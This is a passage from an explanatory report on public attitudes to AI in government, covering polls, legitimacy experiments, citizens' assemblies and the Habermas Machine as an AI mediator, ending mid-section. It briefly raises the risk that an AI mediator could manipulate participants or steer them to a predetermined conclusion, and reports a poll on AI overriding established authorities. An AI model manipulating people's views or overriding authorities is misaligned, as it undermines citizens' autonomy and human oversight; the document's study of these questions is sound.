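Some polls seem to show much more enthusiasm for AI in government than these experiments suggest. In the best-known example, a 2019 survey by the Center for the Governance of Change, 25% of Europeans were "somewhat or totally in favor" of letting an AI make important decisions about running their country. Support ranged from 19% in Portugal to 43% in the Netherlands. World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019) reported that a quarter of Europeans would prefer AI to make policy decisions instead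 of politicians, but someone could agree with the survey's statement and still want politicians to make most decisions.

Later polls vary widely, largely because of their wording:

| Poll | What people responded to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UK, November 2024 | "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians" | Nearly 80% did not support it at all |
| US likely voters under 40, autumn 2025 | Giving an advanced AI system control of most public policy decisions, if AI keeps improving | 41% in favour, 49% against |
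| 69 countries, Global Dialogues round 9 | Whether AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives | 36.6% agreed |
| Survey reported in August 2026 | Whether an AI system or a person would weigh their interests more fairly | Almost 40% chose AI, about 31% a person |

Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025), in *Democracy by algorithm?*, ran the British poll together with one in Japan. They also asked about "AI supporting parliamentarians to take better decisions". On a scale from 1 (no support at all) to 5 (complete support), British respondents gave this advisory role an average of 2.12, and gave AI that replaces politicians' decisions 1.40. Almost half of them gave the advisory role the lowest score. The gap was smaller in Japan, where the averages were 2.48 and 2.21. British graduates were more favourable than non-graduates to AI that helps parliament but less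 favourable to AI that replaces politicians' decisions.

The American poll used much more leading wording, as Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025) shows. The pollsters told respondents that many Americans were unhappy with the effectiveness of officials and politicians, then asked about a proposal to "take power away from most human lawmakers" and give it to AI. Rasmussen conducted the survey with the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, according to Rasmussen Reports' *41% of young voters would give artificial intelligence government power*. In the same poll, 36% supported letting AI determine people's constitutional rights and 35% supported giving it control of the world's largest militaries. It is hard to believe that a third of young voters had thought through either proposal, so the 41% probably includes many people who were expressing frustration with politics.

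The Global Dialogues are surveys by the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, and the ninth round had 1,103 participants. Zarinah Agnew, the project's research director, put the figure for the same comparison in earlier rounds at 37%, so there is no sign of a rising trend. However, *Democracy and AI*, the project's review of its year, put the share at 58% when the comparison was with local elected representatives. The gap could reflect a real difference between local and national politicians or a difference in how the project counted answers. The review also reported that 28% thought an AI system should override established rules or authorities if it calculated a better outcome, which is close to the argument that reliable results are enough.

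The newest figure comes from CleanTechnica's *Study suggests people trust AI more that government and social media* (2026). The question was about a decision affecting daily life, and it compared AI with a person, not a politician or parliament. The figure is evidence that many people expect AI to treat them fairly, but not that they want AI to make laws.

### Why polls and experiments disagree

Polls measure the share of people who prefer AI, whereas these experiments compare average ratings. If 37 out of 100 people rated an AI system one point higher than politicians and the other 63 rated it one point lower, a poll would show that 37% preferred AI, while an experiment would show that AI scored 0.26 points lower on average. Both results would be correct, but the average would hide the large minority that wanted AI to govern.

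Asking people to compare AI with politicians also changes their answers, because it prompts them to think about their representatives, whom many people view badly. University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* describes research by Professor Stoeckel, who found that thinking about AI decisions can make people more aware of human bias. Conversely, in a survey of 11,000 people in several European countries, University of Exeter researchers found that drawing attention to the limits of human decision-making made AI seem less problematic. In the EU budget experiment, by contrast, each participant judged a single arrangement without being reminded of politicians' faults.

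Believing that AI is better at something is also different from wanting it to have power. YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?* reports that in July 2026, 52% of Americans said AI was better at thinking than Donald Trump, and 51% said it was better at thinking than Joe Biden. Estlund's question, "what makes you boss?", applies here, because a voter can think that an AI system reasons better than the president and still want a human president. When Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans about reading medical scans, 81% wanted both AI and a human involved and 3% wanted AI alone, even if AI were proven to be more accurate.

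General questions can also make AI look less popular than it is in a particular case. Lünich and colleagues cite a survey in which only about 15% of Germans favoured using AI in political decisions, yet their own participants rated AI-proposed wind sites about as highly as a council's. The researchers suggest that people are more pragmatic when they consider a concrete problem. The scenario also specified details that the survey left out, such as what data the system would use and who would approve its proposals. Without those details, people who oppose "AI in politics" may be picturing a machine that rules the country.

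The experiments are a better guide than the polls for a government deciding how to use an AI-recommended road plan, because the experiments describe an arrangement it could adopt. The polls are more useful for estimating how many people are dissatisfied with the current arrangement.

### What the experiments leave out

Neither German experiment separates the effect of AI from the effect of deliberation. In the EU budget experiment, politicians decided without citizens' deliberation in the human version. In the wind study, only the human version included deliberation. A better design would have four groups, varying whether officials or an AI system draw up the plan and whether citizens debate it before the decision. If people objected to AI equally with and without a debate, the problem would be the use of AI itself. If they objected only when nobody had debated the plan, a government could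 solve much of the problem by holding a debate.

The participants also had little personal stake in the decisions. The EU budget is remote from most people's lives, and nobody in the wind study learned that a turbine would stand near her own house. In earlier German research, 50% of people accepted wind farms on land in general, but only 35% did when the wind farm was within 500 metres of their home. The Swedish study of religious symbols first asked participants what they wanted and then told some of them that they had lost. The budget and wind experiments did not do this, so they measure average acceptance rather than losers' consent. For a driver who opposes the toll, the AI system's involvement might be one more reason to reject it, or it might hardly matter compared with the cost.

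Participants judged the EU budget without knowing the system's goals. This may have favored AI, since they could each assume that "optimal" meant optimal by their own standards. If they had been told that the system gave economic growth twice as much weight as the environment, some would probably have liked the process more and others much less. A government that publishes the weights its system gives to different goals, as it should if people are to contest them, may get a more divided reaction than the experiment suggests.

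Both experiments took place before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and most participants in 2019 had probably never had a conversation with an AI system. People may have fewer doubts about whether AI can achieve a policy's goals now that they have seen what it can do, and a new version of the experiment might find that AI alone matches or beats politicians on that measure. But a more capable system would not by itself give citizens more influence, and input is the one measure on which AI did worse in every comparison. Giving each citizen an AI representative would address this lack of influence more directly, and researchers have compared this arrangement with a single AI that decides for everyone.

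## What citizens' assemblies do for public acceptance

In the German wind-turbine experiment, people thought citizens had slightly more influence when a citizens' council chose the sites than when an AI system proposed them, though hardly any of those people would ever sit on such a council. Governments that convene citizens' assemblies hope that the work of a few dozen members will make a decision easier for millions of others to accept. Researchers have tested this by asking outsiders, often people whose side has lost, to judge a decision made with or without an assembly's involvement. Their results roughly measure what a government gives up when it adopts an AI system's plan without deliberation.

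### From the lottery to the official response

Organisers usually start by inviting a large number of people at random, and most decline. Of those invited to the G1000, a citizens' summit in Belgium, 3% agreed to attend, and 30% of those then selected did not turn up. For British Columbia's assembly on electoral reform, 7% of those invited agreed. Organisers draw the members by lot from the volunteers, with quotas so that the group resembles the population in gender, age, education and region. They rarely set quotas for political views.

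Luxembourg's climate assembly of 2022 had 60 members and was due to meet about 15 times. In a typical assembly, members first hear from and question experts. They then discuss the problem in small groups, where a facilitator makes sure everyone gets to speak. Finally, they agree or vote on recommendations, which they often publish with their reasons.

Citizens' assemblies' recommendations are almost always advisory, so they take effect only if a government, a parliament or the voters adopt them. In Ireland, assemblies helped bring about same-sex marriage and legal abortion, but a proposal for fixed-term parliaments was not adopted. *Can the use of minipublics backfire* (Van Dijk and Lefevere, 2022) cites an OECD count of 55 assemblies. Governments carried out all the recommendations of about four in ten, some from five in ten, and none from the rest.

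Lafont argued that people outside an assembly have no good reason to defer to it. Her argument does not settle whether an assembly in fact makes them more willing to accept a decision.

### What an assembly does for people who lose

Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022), in *Scaling Up*, asked 1,309 people in Ireland whether the country should introduce a basic income of €200 a week for every adult, which would replace most other benefits and raise taxes. All participants then read that the final decision had gone against their view. A third read that no citizens' assembly had taken part, a third that an assembly had also recommended against their view, and a third that an assembly had sided with them but been overruled. Parliament made the final decision in half the scenarios, and voters made it by referendum in the other half.

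Participants rated the fairness of the process and their willingness to accept the decision from 0 to 10. When the decision followed the assembly's recommendation, fairness ratings were 0.96 points higher than without an assembly, and willingness to accept the decision was 0.58 points higher. When the decision overruled the assembly, fairness ratings were still 0.45 points higher, but acceptance was only 0.14 points higher, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A referendum raised fairness ratings by about 1.5 points and acceptance by about 1.2, more than an assembly did.

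People on the losing side accepted a decision more readily when a group of ordinary citizens had considered the question and decided against them. The assembly did not persuade them, since participants changed their minds about basic income equally often in every group. The effect may be smaller in other settings. Because 71% of the participants favoured the scheme, most of them lost a benefit they had hoped for, and a driver who faces a new toll might be less willing to accept the decision.

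Van Dijk and Lefevere studied transport, a subject much closer to the road plan. They asked 3,102 people in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, to rank eight measures, such as investing in cycle lanes or railways. The participants then read newspaper-style articles about how the Flemish government had decided to spend an extra €10 million. In some versions, 50 citizens picked by lot had heard experts, deliberated and recommended two measures, and the government adopted both, one or neither. In the others, the government decided by itself.

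When the government adopted both of the assembly's recommendations, participants rated the process 0.64 points fairer on a seven-point scale than when it decided without an assembly, and acceptance was 0.45 points higher. When it adopted neither, ratings were lower than with no assembly, by 0.64 points for fairness, 0.53 for acceptance and 0.24 for trust in the Flemish government. Adopting only one also lowered ratings compared with holding no assembly, by 0.15 to 0.32 points depending on the measure. The sample over-represented educated and politically interested people, who may follow such decisions more closely than most.

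The table converts the main results to a scale from 0 to 1 and adds a later Irish experiment on the make-up of assemblies. Each figure is the difference from a decision made by a parliament or government without an assembly.

| Scenario | Perceived fairness | Decision acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland, losers only: decision follows the assembly | +0.10 | +0.06 |
| Ireland, losers only: decision overrules the assembly | +0.05 | +0.01 (not significant) |
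| Belgium: government adopts both recommendations | +0.11 | +0.08 |
| Belgium: government adopts neither | −0.11 | −0.09 |
| Ireland, later experiment, losers only: assembly closely mirrors the population | +0.17 | +0.17 |
| Ireland, later experiment, losers only: the other side has 20 percentage points too many members | −0.01 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

The Belgian and Irish experiments gave different results on whether ignoring an assembly does harm. This may be partly because the government ignored the advice more obviously in Belgium, where it had commissioned the advice and then spent the money on something else. In Ireland, 34% of the people who read about an assembly could not correctly recall its recommendation afterwards, and people who have forgotten that the assembly agreed with them will not resent the government's decision to ignore it. In both experiments,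 most of the benefit disappeared when the government ignored the advice.

### The French climate convention

After the yellow-vest protests, which began in 2018 over a rise in fuel tax, French President Emmanuel Macron convened a citizens' assembly of 150 people chosen by lot. He asked them how France could cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. He promised that their proposals would go "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations. The members met from October 2019 to June 2020 and produced 149 proposals. Macron immediately rejected three and said he would take up the others.

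By a count that Germann and colleagues cite, the government rejected 53% of the proposals and watered down or otherwise modified another 37%, leaving about one in ten intact. When the members met again in early 2021 to rate the government's response, they gave it an average of 3.3 out of 10.

Officials could reasonably say that they had to check whether each proposal was legal, affordable and consistent with the others, and fewer proposals would have been easier to follow. But the French government had raised expectations by promising to apply no filter, whereas participants in the Belgian experiment read that the recommendations were not binding. If people resent a government for not doing what it led them to expect, the French members had more cause for resentment than the experiment's participants.

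The case is weaker evidence about everyone else in France. Nobody can observe how the French would have reacted to the same climate law without a convention, and the public didn't see the convention directly. Suiter, Saude and McNally (2025), in *Climate change assemblies as spaces for the potential mitigation of climate policy*, note that it attracted a great deal of media attention, most of it sceptical. The government also took up more than a third of the French proposals in a weaker form, which the experiments don't test. Germann and colleagues say that neither their experiment nor the Belgian one can show what happens in such cases, or when a government ignores one assembly after another.

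The French and Belgian evidence suggests that a government that combines an assembly with an AI system takes a risk if it adopts only part of what the assembly asks for. Suppose a ministry asks an assembly what the road plan should achieve, feeds the answers to the system, and adopts a plan that reflects only half of them. If the Belgian result holds, people would think worse of that process than if the ministry had never asked. Machani, Averchenkova and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Deliberative Mini-Publics*, studied assemblies in Belgium, Sweden and Ireland and stress the need for strong political commitment. The safest time to secure that commitment is before the invitations go out, when ministers can still limit the question to matters where they are willing to follow the answer.

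### Who has to be in the room

The later Irish experiment used the same basic-income proposal with 1,308 people. Again the decision went against every participant, and in every scenario with an assembly, parliament had followed the assembly's recommendation. The scenarios varied how well the assembly matched the population. When the match was close, perceived fairness and acceptance both rose by 0.17 on the 0-to-1 scale, the largest gain in any of these experiments. When the assembly had 5 percentage points too many people who had initially disagreed with the participant, the gain fell to 0.08. With 20 points too many, there was no gain. Five points too many university graduates cut the gain in fairness to 0.09 and the gain in acceptance to 0.05.

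Real assemblies often differ from the population by this much. In Luxembourg, 43% of the members found politics very interesting, compared with 24% of the population, and 80% were satisfied with the government, compared with 60%. While the assembly was still meeting, researchers gave residents one such figure each. On average, this had no significant effect on residents' willingness to accept whatever the assembly proposed. The figures had an effect when they contradicted what residents already thought. Residents who had doubted the assembly became 0.5 points more accepting, on a scale from 0 to 10, when they learned that it had the right proportions of Luxembourg nationals and foreigners. Supporters became less accepting when they learned that it had too many people who were satisfied with the government or too few with little education.

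The two countries probably differ because of timing. The Luxembourg assembly had not yet recommended anything, so nobody had lost. The Irish participants had just read that an assembly with too many opponents had helped defeat them, which gave them an obvious reason to call it rigged.

People also seem to care more about shared opinions than shared demographics. Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, showed British respondents pairs of invented candidates for an assembly and asked which would represent them better. The candidates differed in seven characteristics, such as age, gender, ethnicity and region, and in their party, their concern about climate change, or both. Party mattered by far the most to the 1,151 people who considered a general assembly. For a climate assembly, concern about climate change mattered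 most when respondents couldn't see the candidates' party. When a second group of 576 people saw both, party came first and climate concern second, ahead of every demographic characteristic.

Kalayci and colleagues then simulated drawing assemblies from their 1,151 respondents. Assemblies that met quotas for demographics and party matched the group's spread of opinion on climate change no better than a random draw. Only a quota for climate concern improved the match. Organisers of an assembly on tolls would therefore have to ask volunteers their views on tolls before selecting them, which few organisers do. The respondents' choices fit the Irish result, in which an excess of opponents was the only fault that eliminated the entire gain, although they chose between individuals and did not rate an assembly's legitimacy.

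### People who distrust politicians

Nearly all of the gain in the first Irish experiment came from people who rated their trust in politicians at 5 or lower out of 10. Among those with more trust, an assembly made no difference to fairness or acceptance, even when the decision followed its advice.

Kim, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Participatory process, anti-elitism, and legitimacy beliefs in local policy-making*, found a similar pattern in South Korea. They told 2,083 adults about two local decisions, one to spend more on a public park and one to merge schools that were losing pupils. In each case participants read either that the authorities had decided without the public or that they had consulted a forum of citizens. The forum made the process seem more legitimate to both supporters and opponents of the policy. The effect was clear among people with strong anti-elite attitudes and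 absent among the few who thought well of politicians. The study measured these attitudes by agreement with statements such as that elected officials talk a lot but do not act.

Kim and colleagues asked only whether the process was legitimate, fair and appropriate. They point out that someone can answer yes and still oppose the policy, and that the decisions concerned other people's towns. The forum helped losers more than winners in the school merger, but winners more than losers in the park case. Their after-the-fact guess is that a merger takes something away from one side, which makes a fair hearing more valuable to that side. If so, an assembly could do some good for a toll, which also imposes a loss.

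### Influence, resemblance and reasons

A citizens' assembly could raise public acceptance because the government heeds it, because its members resemble the wider public, or because its members exchange reasons with each other. These experiments directly vary the first two factors but barely vary the third.

The strongest evidence is for the effect of following an assembly's recommendations. In Belgium, adopting both recommendations rather than neither raised ratings of fairness by almost 1.3 points and acceptance by 1 point on the seven-point scale, more than any other feature did. The Irish gap was smaller, about half a point on a scale from 0 to 10, and has a second possible explanation. When the decision followed the assembly, two separate bodies had reached the same conclusion, and people on the losing side may have taken this agreement as a sign that the decision was sensible.

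Resemblance can matter just as much, provided that people know who the members are, but choosing members by lottery may not in itself make an assembly seem more legitimate. *The right kind of participation* (Jacobs and Kaufmann, 2021) found that a process with an assembly seemed more legitimate than one that excluded citizens, but no more legitimate than one open to anyone. Open meetings tend to attract people who already have strong views, so an assembly should in principle represent the public much better. Study participants either did not think about this or did not mind. They may care whether their own side is fairly represented but have little interest in how organisers achieve this.

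Deliberative theorists value reason-giving more than any other part of a citizens' assembly, but its separate effect on outsiders is the least certain. In the most relevant study, *Public trust in advisory mini-publics*, Himmelroos, Jäske and Setälä (2025) surveyed 2,992 people in Finland about a real citizens' jury on climate policy. They varied whether participants read that university researchers had helped to organise the jury, that its members were a random sample, and that members had heard experts. None of these details raised overall trust in the jury, but reading its recommendations together with its justifications did. Because participants read both together, the result doesn't show whether they responded to the reasons or simply liked the proposals, and trusting a jury is not the same as accepting a policy one opposes.

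Other results suggest that giving outsiders reasons does more to inform them than to win their acceptance. The University of Turku's *Citizens’ Jury Statement Increased Readers’ Knowledge of the Issue* describes a field experiment on forest policy in which people learned from reading a jury's statement. Suiter and colleagues surveyed 5,556 people in five European countries. Some read about an invented climate assembly, with more or less detail about how it worked, and a control group read nothing about it. Reading about the assembly barely changed most people's belief that climate policies are harmful or ineffective. In the Swedish classrooms, discussion made a teacher's decision seem fairer but hardly more acceptable.

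None of these experiments compared an assembly that deliberated with an otherwise identical group that only voted, which is the comparison needed to isolate the effect of reasons. It would also help predict how people would react to the oracle that reports an assembly's vote without convening it. If outsiders accept a result because people like them chose it and the government listened, they might see a trusted oracle's result as almost as legitimate, though the normative objection that nobody gave the losers any reasons would remain.

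### The benchmark for an AI-recommended policy

When a government follows an assembly's recommendations, acceptance of the decision rises by roughly 0.06 to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, and by up to 0.17 if people learn that the assembly closely mirrors the population. In the EU budget experiment, a plan that an AI system proposed and politicians approved did about as well as one from politicians alone, so it would trail such an assembly by about 0.06 to 0.08. A plan that AI imposed alone scored about 0.09 below the politicians' plan, which would put it around 0.15 behind the assembly. These comparisons with assemblies combine results from different countries, issues and samples. The one direct comparison, on wind turbines, suggests a smaller gap, since the council's advantage in acceptance over an AI proposal with official approval was probably no more than 0.04.

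An AI system might close the gap by finding a policy that more people like. Going by the Swedish survey on begging, to match the Belgian assembly's gain it would have to give about 18 more people in every hundred the result they wanted. Even then, it would not reproduce the Irish gain, which was among people who did not get the result they wanted.

Most real assemblies also fall short of the benchmark. Their effect on outsiders depends on people having heard of them, and Suiter and colleagues cite research in which more than 40% of Germans had never heard of citizens' assemblies. The Belgian result suggests that a government that follows only some of an assembly's advice, as about half of those in the OECD's count did, may end up with less perceived legitimacy than if it had decided alone. The relevant comparison for a cabinet with an AI-recommended plan is therefore a well-publicised, balanced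 assembly whose advice it would actually take. If it isn't prepared to hold one, it loses much less perceived legitimacy by going without an assembly.

The loss is likely to be largest among people who distrust politicians. They are the ones who respond to assemblies, whereas in the OECD's survey people who trusted their government tended to be more positive about its use of AI. A minister's approval made the AI system's EU budget acceptable to the average participant, but it may do least to reassure this group, since a minister is a politician.

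## AI as a mediator between people who deliberate

A government that wants the benefits of a citizens' assembly without the time and expense could use AI to run the discussion rather than to choose the policy. Assemblies need facilitators and take up weeks of their members' spare time, so only a few dozen or a few hundred people can take part. An AI mediator could do some of the facilitators' work in seconds and, in principle, for thousands of people at once.

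The best-tested mediator of this kind is the Habermas Machine. Researchers at Google DeepMind built it and named it after Jürgen Habermas, who argued that rational people will reach agreement if they deliberate under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

### How the Habermas Machine works

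Suppose five people are considering whether their city should introduce a road toll. Each privately writes a paragraph giving their view and some reasons. In the experiments, participants had five minutes for this, wrote 65 words on average, and did not see one another's paragraphs.

The system then looks for a statement that the whole group might endorse. It uses two language models, both versions of DeepMind's Chinchilla with extra training. A drafting model reads the five opinions and writes 16 candidate statements. A much smaller prediction model, trained on rankings by earlier participants, takes one person's opinion at a time and estimates how that person would rank the 16 drafts.

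The system treats the five predicted rankings as ballots and counts them with the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares candidates in pairs. A draft that would beat every other draft head to head wins, and the rule can also settle cases where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Language models often produce several nearly identical drafts, which would split their supporters' votes under some voting rules but not under the Schulze method.

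Up to this point nobody in the group has voted. The system has predicted what people would choose, as the oracle predicts an assembly's decision, but unlike the oracle's users, the group then checks the prediction. The system repeats the process to produce several winning drafts, and the five people rate and rank them. Each person then privately writes a critique of the top-ranked statement. The system drafts new statements that take the critiques into account, and the group ranks those too. Finally, each person chooses between the best initial statement and the best revised one. The procedure takes about 15 minutes per question.

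### What happened in the experiments

The researchers compared the system with human mediators by putting 439 people into 75 groups and picking one member of each at random to mediate. These mediators received training and could earn a bonus for each statement that their group preferred. Participants preferred the AI system's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The AI's statements were longer, which people tended to like, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found the AI's statements clearer, more informative and less influenced by the writer's own opinion, but not fairer as summaries or more likely to include the minority's view.

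The human mediators were members of the public, so the comparison is weak evidence about professional mediators. It also covered only first drafts, because this experiment had no critique stage. On the other hand, the AI mediator was built on Chinchilla, a model from 2022, and a current model with the same special training would probably write better statements.

The critiques improved the statements. In the three main groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the initial one in 64% to 68% of choices. They might have preferred it only because they had worked on it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which some of the revised statements ignored the critiques. Participants ranked the statements that used the critiques above those that ignored them.

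The discussions also changed some people's views. The researchers measured a group's agreement by subtracting the smaller side's share from the larger side's, so a group that split three to two scored 20 points and a unanimous one scored 100. Agreement rose by about eight points on average, roughly as much as if one person in every five groups had joined the majority. In one of the main groups of participants, the share of discussion groups that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

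When 372 other people only read and rated one another's opinions, agreement did not change, so the mediation seems to have had an effect that reading opposing views did not. That effect may not depend on AI, though, because in an exploratory analysis views converged about as much when a human mediator wrote the winning statement.

### How the minority fared

A mediator that maximizes average approval could write what the majority thinks and ignore everyone else. To check for this, the researchers used software that turns text into numbers and measured where each statement fell between "agree" and "disagree". In divided groups, minorities made up 29% of members on average, and the initial statements gave their opinions a weight of 0.29. After the critiques, that weight rose to 0.36.

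The majority still grew more often than the minority, in 29% to 32% of discussions compared with 20% to 26%. Dissenters had more influence on the final text than their numbers would suggest, but they were also more likely to change sides. The analysis can't show whether they did so because they heard better arguments or because they noticed they were outnumbered.

The researchers also held a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to match the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks and discussed nine questions in small groups. Opinion shifted in the same direction across groups on five of the questions.

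| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is strongest for prisons and asylum. Views on Brexit did not change. The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025), a report of a talk by two of the researchers, quotes Tessler calling the approach "minimally deliberative" and records his view that it had little effect on deeply entrenched issues.

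Shifts like these raise the question of whether the AI system was steering people. The researchers found no significant link between the slant of the statements a group saw and the direction in which its views moved. However, the test could have missed a modest influence. That would matter if one system mediated discussions across a whole country, because it would affect far more people than a slightly biased human facilitator does.

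### Participation, equality and quality

The political scientist James Fishkin argues that democracies struggle to achieve mass participation, equal influence and careful deliberation at the same time. A national vote gives millions of people equal influence but doesn't require them to think the issue through. A citizens' assembly supports equality and careful thought, but only for a few people. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, assessed how far their own system could ease the conflict between these goals.

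The researchers are most hopeful about participation, because a language model can read a thousand written opinions that nobody could reconcile by hand. They suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten. The system would find common ground at each table, then among the tables in each of ten clusters, and finally among the clusters. Residents could inspect the statement at every level, since it is hard to check whether a statement that draws on 1,000 opinions includes an opinion that nobody held. The researchers have tested only groups of up to five, and they warn that statements for large groups could become short and bland.

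AI mediation also saves more time for the mediator than for the participants. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. If a question takes 15 minutes, each resident spends that time on it whether five or a thousand take part.

The system gives each participant's predicted ranking the same weight, but this treats participants equally only if the predictions are equally accurate for everyone. Language models may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words. If the model predicts such a person's ranking wrongly, her vote can count toward a statement she dislikes. Tessler and colleagues suggest letting participants see and correct the predictions.

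The counting rule is also a political choice. An earlier version of the system let its designers choose between weighing everyone's satisfaction equally and considering only the least satisfied person. The later version counts rankings, which makes it harder to gain influence by exaggerating one's feelings. Each rule could produce a different statement from the same opinions, so a government would have to explain its choice.

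The system did not check the quality of what people wrote and has no way to check facts, so ill-informed opinions can produce an ill-informed statement. Ordinary assemblies reduce this problem by hearing experts, a stage that the virtual assembly skipped. Tessler and colleagues propose that AI could supply balanced information and help people to express themselves, but they also see a risk that it could manipulate people or lead them to a predetermined conclusion.

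The experiments also relied on participants being sincere, which was reasonable when nothing depended on the result. If a statement might determine policy on a toll, a motoring organisation could tell its members to submit extreme opinions to pull the text towards their position. Tessler and colleagues do not know how well the system would withstand this.

### Agreement without conversation

Most critics object that participants write to a machine and never to each other. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), an outside evaluation of the system, credited it with encouraging people to look beyond their initial opinions but called it a very controlled form of deliberation. The technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra, in *Computation and Deliberation* (BLOG@CACM), denies that it is deliberation. He argues that friction between people helps them understand what their opponents value, and he criticises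 the 2024 study for not measuring whether participants came to respect or trust one another. Without such measures, he thinks, the machine may create only an illusion of consensus.

The Habermas Machine is better at changing people's minds than at letting them exchange reasons. Participants respond to one another's reasons only after a language model has blended them into one text, so they can't ask each other what they meant or tell which argument came from whom. But because they write privately, nobody can dominate the discussion, and shy people don't have to speak in front of strangers. The experiments can't show whether these benefits outweigh the drawbacks because no group held an ordinary conversation.

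AI can also help people who talk to each other. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Revel, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 1,173 Americans in 391 small groups. Some participants first talked to a chatbot that helped them think through their own position without pushing them towards a view. Their group discussions scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on a standard index of deliberative quality than discussions without preparation, and 0.27 higher than discussions after unassisted reflection. The benefit was greatest in groups that disagreed. This arrangement keeps the conversation that Sætra wants to protect, but it does not reduce the time people must give.

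People can also agree on a statement without agreeing on a policy. Five residents might all endorse the sentence "Traffic should fall, and nobody should be unable to afford to get to work." A supporter of the toll would read it as a case for a toll with discounts, and an opponent would read it as a case against any toll, so their agreement would bring the council no closer to a decision.

Tessler and colleagues accept much of this. They define common ground as claims that people accept for the purposes of a discussion, whether or not they deeply believe them. They don't intend the system to produce binding policies, and they think a useful statement could also set out what the group disagrees about. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that designers could simply instruct the system to highlight disagreement.

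The 2024 system sought the statement with the most support. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that this design overvalues agreement and reduces citizens to writing and rating opinions. The designers also had a language model generate the discussion questions and then removed those likely to provoke offensive comments, so participants had no say in the agenda. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, questions the kind of agreement such a system produces. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe's point is that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. The same article concludes that people's endorsement is not enough, and that participants must be able to trace, contest and reshape how a system represents them.

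To be useful for an AI-recommended policy, mediation would have to let the public influence specific decisions within it, as a case from American medicine shows. In the early 2000s, critics argued that the system for allocating donated kidneys might be unfair to elderly people and some demographic groups. After many rounds of public consultation, patients, doctors and advocates helped to replace it with an algorithm that weighs ten factors. Tessler and colleagues present this as a success whose one serious flaw was that it took 20 years. An AI mediator could probably have collected and summarised the opinions much faster. But the public needed to influence how much weight the algorithm gave to a patient's age, and a statement that the system should be "fair to the old and the young" would not have specified that.

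### Hearing about AI mediation and trying it

Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments had already agreed to take part and were paid. A real assembly depends on volunteers, and some may decline if they learn that AI will run the discussion. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) tested this with a representative sample of 1,850 adults in Germany in February 2025.

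Each participant read descriptions of six of the 12 tasks involved in running a deliberation, which included recruiting a balanced group, summarising contributions, checking facts and translating. Three of the six were performed by AI and three by humans, assigned at random. After each description, participants said how interested they would be in taking part and answered questions about quality, such as whether the process would be fair and whether they would trust it.

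When AI did the task, participants were less willing to join by 0.30 points (about 0.15 standard deviations) and rated the quality 0.29 points lower (about 0.22 standard deviations). The drop in willingness is about as large as the average gap between AI and humans in Li and colleagues' meta-analysis.

People particularly disliked AI that summarised content, highlighted or structured arguments, or combined opinions. These tasks are central to the Habermas Machine, and many researchers consider them AI's most promising contribution to deliberation. By contrast, people rated AI and human fact-checkers similarly.

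The penalty was larger among people who were more worried about AI. AI reduced willingness by 0.30 points for someone with average attitudes, by an estimated 0.47 or so for someone one standard deviation more concerned about its risks, and by about 0.13 for someone one standard deviation less concerned. The penalty was smaller among people who saw more benefits in AI or thought it could develop humanlike traits, such as a sense of humour. On these estimates, a person one standard deviation more favourable than average on all three attitudes would slightly prefer AI. Experience with AI made a small difference to willingness and none to ratings of quality. General attitudes to technology made no difference to either.

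Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this a new "deliberative divide" because it doesn't follow familiar gaps in education or income. Quotas for age and education would therefore not correct it. An assembly that used AI to discuss an AI-recommended road plan might attract too few people who distrust AI, and those people would have good reason to say that it did not represent them. In the later Irish experiment, an assembly with too many members from the other side did not increase perceived legitimacy among the losers.

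People who have used AI mediation are much more positive. In the 2024 surveys, participants mostly felt they had influenced the result and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. After two-thirds of the discussions, they said the final group statement expressed their current position better than their original text did. Tessler and colleagues also cite a study of Stanford University's online platform, where people with an automated moderator rated their discussions about as highly as people with human moderators did.

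These findings do not contradict the German result. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch point out that laboratory participants are required or paid to take part, whereas real deliberation is voluntary. Most of their respondents were judging something they had never tried, like a citizen invited to an assembly. Experience might reassure people, but sceptics who decline to take part won't get it.

A better test would be to invite a random sample of the public to a real discussion, tell half of them that AI would mediate it, and record who came and what they thought afterwards. Researchers should also ask people outside the discussion whether they would accept the result. Most people would know an AI-mediated assembly only from the news, so their reactions may be closer to the German respondents' doubts than to the participants' satisfaction.

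### Hearing the other side and losing anyway

The Habermas Machine is designed to produce a statement that everyone can endorse. Another use of AI is meant to help people accept decisions that go against them. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that shows people the experiences behind one another's views, and tests its effect on losers' consent.

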